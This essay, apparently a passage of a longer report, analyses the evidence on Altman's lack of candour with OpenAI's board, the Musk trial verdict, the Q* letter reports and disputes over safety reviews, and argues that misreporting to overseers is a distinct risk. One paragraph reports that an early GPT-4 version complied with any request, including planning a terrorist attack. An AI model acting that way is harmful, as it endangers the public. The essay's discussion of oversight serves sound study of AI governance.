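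David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side, told the jury that it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events and judged how bad that conduct would be, so his opinion is not evidence that it happened.

### How many separate accounts?

Murati, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Zilis all gave evidence against Altman, but their accounts were not all independent. Much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and Toner and McCauley each cited senior managers' worries among their reasons for removing him. Jurors heard that Altman set executives against one another first from Murati, then from the two directors and finally from Sutskever, but a large part of this evidence may have come from Murati.

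One of the five accounts, Sutskever's, thus relies mainly on Murati's material, and two more, Toner's and McCauley's, rely on it in part. Murati and Zilis described what they had seen themselves. This count is a little unfair to Sutskever. His documents came from Murati, but he worked with Altman for eight years and must have formed some of his opinion from that, so his distrust may not have come from her.

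Most of Murati's material concerns how Altman treated his managers and what he told them. The board's statement, though, accused him of a lack of candour "in his communications with the board". The main evidence on that accusation comes from the directors, and hardly any of it depends on her account.

The directors learned about the ChatGPT launch, the startup fund and the alleged remark about McCauley without Murati's help. The remark is the most valuable evidence of the three, because Sutskever was one of the people who heard it and McCauley knew whether it was true. Sutskever had at one point supported Toner's departure, so he had no obvious motive to invent a remark that made her look like the victim of a trick.

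Toner and McCauley were not fully independent of each other either. They spent weeks discussing Altman before they voted, lost their seats together and later wrote an article together. People who discuss the same events that often tend to use the same phrases, and the reasons they listed at the trial were very similar. This matters little for ChatGPT and the fund, where the basic facts are not in dispute, but more for broad judgments such as "resistance to oversight", where they may be reporting a view they reached jointly.

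The directors' testimony is better evidence than the memo that Altman was not candid with the board, although the memo is the longest document in the case and the one the press quotes most. If Murati had never spoken to Sutskever, the memo would have been much thinner, and the directors might never have found the confidence to act. But they would still have had the three incidents they noticed themselves, which bear most directly on the sentence they published. With only Murati's complaints, they could reasonably have concluded that Altman was a difficult and sometimes deceptive boss, but they would have had much weaker grounds for accusing him of a lack of candour with *them*.

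A detailed account from D'Angelo would add more than anything further from Murati or Sutskever. He probably asked for the memo, and his email led to the discovery about the fund. He alone stayed on the board and kept working with Altman, so he had less cause for resentment than the two women who left it.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late; the limit was three years (Fortune, 2026). The nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case, though she could have decided otherwise because the jury was advisory.

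The verdict does not show whether Altman was candid with his board. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, so they never had to decide whom they believed.

A decision on the merits would not have settled whether Altman was candid with the directors in 2023 either, because neither claim before the jury depended on it. The claims were breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. Altman's credibility mattered because the jurors would have had to weigh his word against Musk's about what the founders had promised one another. A finding for Musk might have suggested that they distrusted Altman's account, but the events in question mostly took place years before his dismissal.

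Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims orally in court, including the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, and said a brief written ruling would follow. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder quotes his argument that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, not whether they had, but the verdict form contains no finding that they did.

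One difficulty for Musk's appeal is that the jury decided a question of fact, when he should have known enough to sue, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Gonzalez Rogers herself said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", DW reported. The Ninth Circuit is not known to have ruled. To revive the case, it would first have to address Musk's delay, not Altman's honesty. A second trial could hear from the same witnesses again, and perhaps from some of the colleagues whom Sutskever never asked.

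## Was the board warning about a dangerous AI system?

The board was probably not warning about a dangerous AI system. No public evidence shows that the directors removed Altman because a model or a discovery frightened them. Three of the seven matters that McCauley and Toner described under oath concerned safety reviews, but in each case the complaint was about what Altman had said, or failed to say, about the review.

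### The letter about Q*

On 22 November 2023, hours after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before his dismissal. They had warned of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity, according to two people familiar with the matter. These sources called the letter one factor in the dismissal, among a longer list of grievances (*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, 2023). The list included a worry that OpenAI was selling advances before it understood their consequences.

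The story linked the letter to a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". One source said that, with vast computing resources, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems. It performed only at the level of grade-school students, but solving the problems at all made researchers very optimistic about its future. A language model writes by predicting the next word and can answer the same question in many ways, but a mathematical problem has one right answer. Researchers hoped that a system able to find that answer might also reason well enough to help with new science.

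Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The researchers who supposedly wrote the letter did not respond to Reuters, and the sources did not specify which dangers the letter described. Several sources confirmed that an "AI scientist" team at OpenAI, formed from the earlier Code Gen and Math Gen groups, was trying to improve the reasoning of existing models.

Altman's words made the story more believable. The day before his dismissal, he told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room for four major advances at OpenAI, the latest "in the last couple weeks". Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, suggested that he may have meant Q*. If he did, Q* probably came too late to have started the move against him. Toner has said that the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal in late October,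 and Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year. A discovery in early November could still have added to their worries.

### Who confirmed it and who denied it

The closest thing to confirmation was an internal message from Murati. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and a letter to the board in it. According to The Verge (2023), Reuters reported that Murati had told employees the letter "precipitated the board's actions". An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, replied that Murati had told staff what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy. Reuters seems to have softened the passage, because a newspaper reprint from two days later includes the company's reply and omits the quoted phrase. The source and the spokesperson may both have described the message honestly, since an employee who reads that reporters are about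 to write about a letter could easily take this as confirmation that the letter exists.

A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. Semafor's source said much the same a week later. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) summarises a report in The Messenger, in which two people familiar with the board's thinking also denied the story and said it was unclear whether anyone had ever written a letter. All these sources were unnamed, and some may have been the same people talking to several reporters. But anyone who wanted to make the directors look good had a reason to confirm the story, because a threat to humanity would have been a far more impressive justification than any the board had given.

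The project was real. Two people familiar with it told The Atlantic that OpenAI had applied the algorithm to mathematical problems, but they doubted it was a big enough breakthrough to cause dread.

None of the four directors is known to have said that Q* mattered to their decision. When Toner (2023) left the board on 29 November, she wrote on X that "our decision was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She did not mention Q*, but she was contradicting a popular view of the dismissal. Robison reported that Vinod Khosla had blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for a decision that could have delayed the benefits of AI. The directors had given the same explanation as Toner before the Q* story appeared, in a memo of 19 November, quoted by Field, which said Altman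 had undermined their ability "to effectively supervise the company".

As OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever would probably have known about Q* without a letter. Yet he began his memo to the independent directors with Altman's alleged lying and his treatment of executives.

### What became of the research

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Reuters had reported in July that a reasoning project called Strawberry was formerly known as Q*, and the press later identified Strawberry with o1. OpenAI said o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The company rated o1's overall risk as "medium" on its own scale and sold it to the public.

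The researchers who got excited about grade-school mathematics in 2023 were therefore right that the work was important. That makes it more plausible that some of them were worried enough to write a letter, but it doesn't show that the directors read one or acted on it.

### The GPT-4 Turbo episode

The best-documented safety dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a much less dramatic system. It was a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer texts, and OpenAI announced it at its developer conference eleven days before the dismissal.

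OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review new models before release, but its reviews could not prove that a model was safe. According to Robertson and Lopatto, Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Even so, whether a model had gone through the DSB was a definite fact that the directors could ask about.

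Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she understood him to be telling the truth, she answered "No". Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

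By her account, the review took place because she checked what the chief executive had told her. She gave no sign of thinking that the model itself was dangerous.

Peters wrote that Altman had lied to her, but her "No" doesn't quite prove it. She knew what Kwon had told her but may not have known what Kwon or another lawyer had told Altman. Altman could have misunderstood the advice or treated a casual remark as official clearance. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that by the autumn of 2023 Altman was "not always" candid with her, which makes the innocent explanation somewhat less likely. Altman's general denials in court don't explain why his account differed from Kwon's.

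The independent directors learned of the episode from Sutskever's memo, which covered it under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Murati had supplied the screenshots, and Sutskever had not checked with Kwon. In his deposition, Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB.

If Sutskever did not know that Murati had sent the model for review, the directors who read his memo may not have known either. They would have had more reason for alarm if they believed OpenAI had released the model without a review.

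Musk's lawyers went further at the trial. According to The Mendocino Voice, Steven Molo asked the nonprofit expert David Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Murati's testimony, which the jury had watched the day before, contradicts the claim that there was no review. But Schizer's reasoning would still apply to a false statement about the lawyers' advice, even though Murati kept that statement from having any effect.

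### What the directors heard about safety

Altman allegedly made the remark about the lawyers to Murati, so it can't show by itself that he lacked candour with the board. What he told the directors about three enhancements to GPT-4 is more direct evidence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that only one of the three had received safety approval. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman had told the board all three had passed, and that this contributed to the decision to remove him. Of the three safety disputes, this one best fits the board's statement, because it concerns a specific report to the directors that could be checked against the DSB's records.

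According to Hagey's book, one release, the GPT-4 test in India, did skip review. McCauley confirmed this too. The test may have been connected with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered Bing's chatbot months before it became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, but did not say when GPT-4 was first involved. If Microsoft ran the test, Altman may not have decided to skip the review himself, and the complaint against him would be that he did not tell the directors once he knew.

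Toner made the general complaint most clearly on The TED AI Show in May 2024. Marcus quotes her in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* as saying that Altman repeatedly gave the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. She said this made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes were working or what might need to change, which Marcus found "pretty scary".

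Toner's word "inaccurate" is milder than "lying", which she used about other incidents on the same podcast, and it leaves open whether Altman knew the information was wrong. She gave no dates. The three GPT-4 enhancements fit her description, but they are a single case and can't establish "multiple occasions". She described directors who could not tell whether the safety processes worked, but she did not say that the processes had let a dangerous model through.

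At least one director had heard a direct warning about a model. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, found that an early version would carry out any request, from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. A supposedly safer version behaved almost the same way. He took his concerns to a director and urged the board to try the model. Labenz's warning is not among the reasons McCauley confirmed for the dismissal.

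### How the dismissal could be "not about safety"

OpenAI said in its summary of the WilmerHale review that neither product safety nor the pace of development caused the dismissal. Toner also said the dismissal was not about AI safety, but McCauley testified that misleading statements about safety reviews had contributed to it.

These accounts are compatible if a "concern about product safety" means a belief that a product was dangerous. A director could think GPT-4 Turbo was probably harmless and still object to being told falsely that lawyers had waived its review. The director would then have lost trust in the person who said so, and the summary gives a loss of trust as the reason for the dismissal.

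If the phrase covers any worry about how OpenAI checked its products, McCauley's testimony contradicts the summary. OpenAI had a commercial interest in reassuring customers, so it may have chosen words that sound broader than the finding. The narrower meaning is still more likely because it fits what the directors said before and after the review.

The board's concerns about trust and safety were not completely separate. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". In The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, Toner says the aim was to make the company "more able to achieve its mission", which was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity. Even if the directors saw no dangerous system in 2023,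 they could have worried about relying on Altman's reports when OpenAI built one.

### Two kinds of warning

Suppose an airline mechanic finds a crack in a plane's wing. The airline should ground that plane. Now suppose another mechanic finds that a supervisor has been signing off inspections nobody carried out. This doesn't show that any plane has a crack, and most are probably sound, but the airline can no longer rely on the supervisor's signature for any of them.

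A warning that an AI system is dangerous calls for different evidence and a different response than a warning that overseers are receiving unreliable reports.

| | Warning about a system | Warning about reports |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Researchers say that Q* could threaten humanity | Directors say that Altman misreported which changes had passed review |
| How to check it | Test the system | Compare what the directors heard with the records |
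| What a customer could reasonably do | Stop using the system until someone has tested it | Keep using the products, but ask for proof that reviews took place |
| What a regulator could reasonably do | Ask the company to delay or withdraw the system | Demand the review records and appoint outside inspectors |

A hypothetical example shows why false reports might worry directors much more than they would worry customers. Suppose one new model in twenty has a serious flaw, and a safety review catches nine out of ten flawed models. If a chief executive always tells the truth when saying that a model has passed, about 0.5% of the models said to have passed are flawed. If only one such statement in three is true, and the other models were never reviewed, the share rises to about 3.5%.

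A customer using one of these models is still very unlikely to have a flawed one, but a board that oversees forty releases should now expect one or two flawed models to reach the public. Previously, it would have expected fewer than one per hundred releases.

False reports about a review matter less if the review is poor. If it catches only half of the flawed models, the two figures become about 2.6% and 4.2%. Toner's description of the DSB as "slapdash" therefore weakens the argument that misreporting its decisions greatly increased the danger. A slapdash review would also have given the directors more reason to want accurate information, since they could not improve it without knowing when it took place and what it missed.

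The statement gave outsiders little reason to believe that the board had found a dangerous model, a belief that could reasonably have led them to stop using OpenAI's products and call for an immediate outside inspection. The directors described a problem with oversight, saying that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board in "its ability to exercise its responsibilities". An outsider who took them at their word had no new reason to fear ChatGPT, but did have reason to give less weight to OpenAI's assurances about safety, and to ask which models had gone through the DSB and who could confirm it. The denials about Q* did not answer those questions.

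People can also misuse a warning about reports. Testing a model can't refute such a warning, since even a harmless model may have skipped its review, so a critic could repeat the accusation indefinitely. It is fair to expect the critic to identify a specific report and the record that contradicts it, as the directors could have done with the three GPT-4 enhancements.

The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned about how information reaches overseers. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety. They wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, overseers will hear less about every future model, including any dangerous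 ones. An anonymous survey of the remaining staff would be one way to check.

Outside inspectors make overseers less dependent on executives. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site and rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. How useful the assessors are will depend on which records they can see and whether they can report bad news over the company's objections. In 2023, an assessor with access to the DSB's records could have told the directors within a day how many of the three enhancements had passed.
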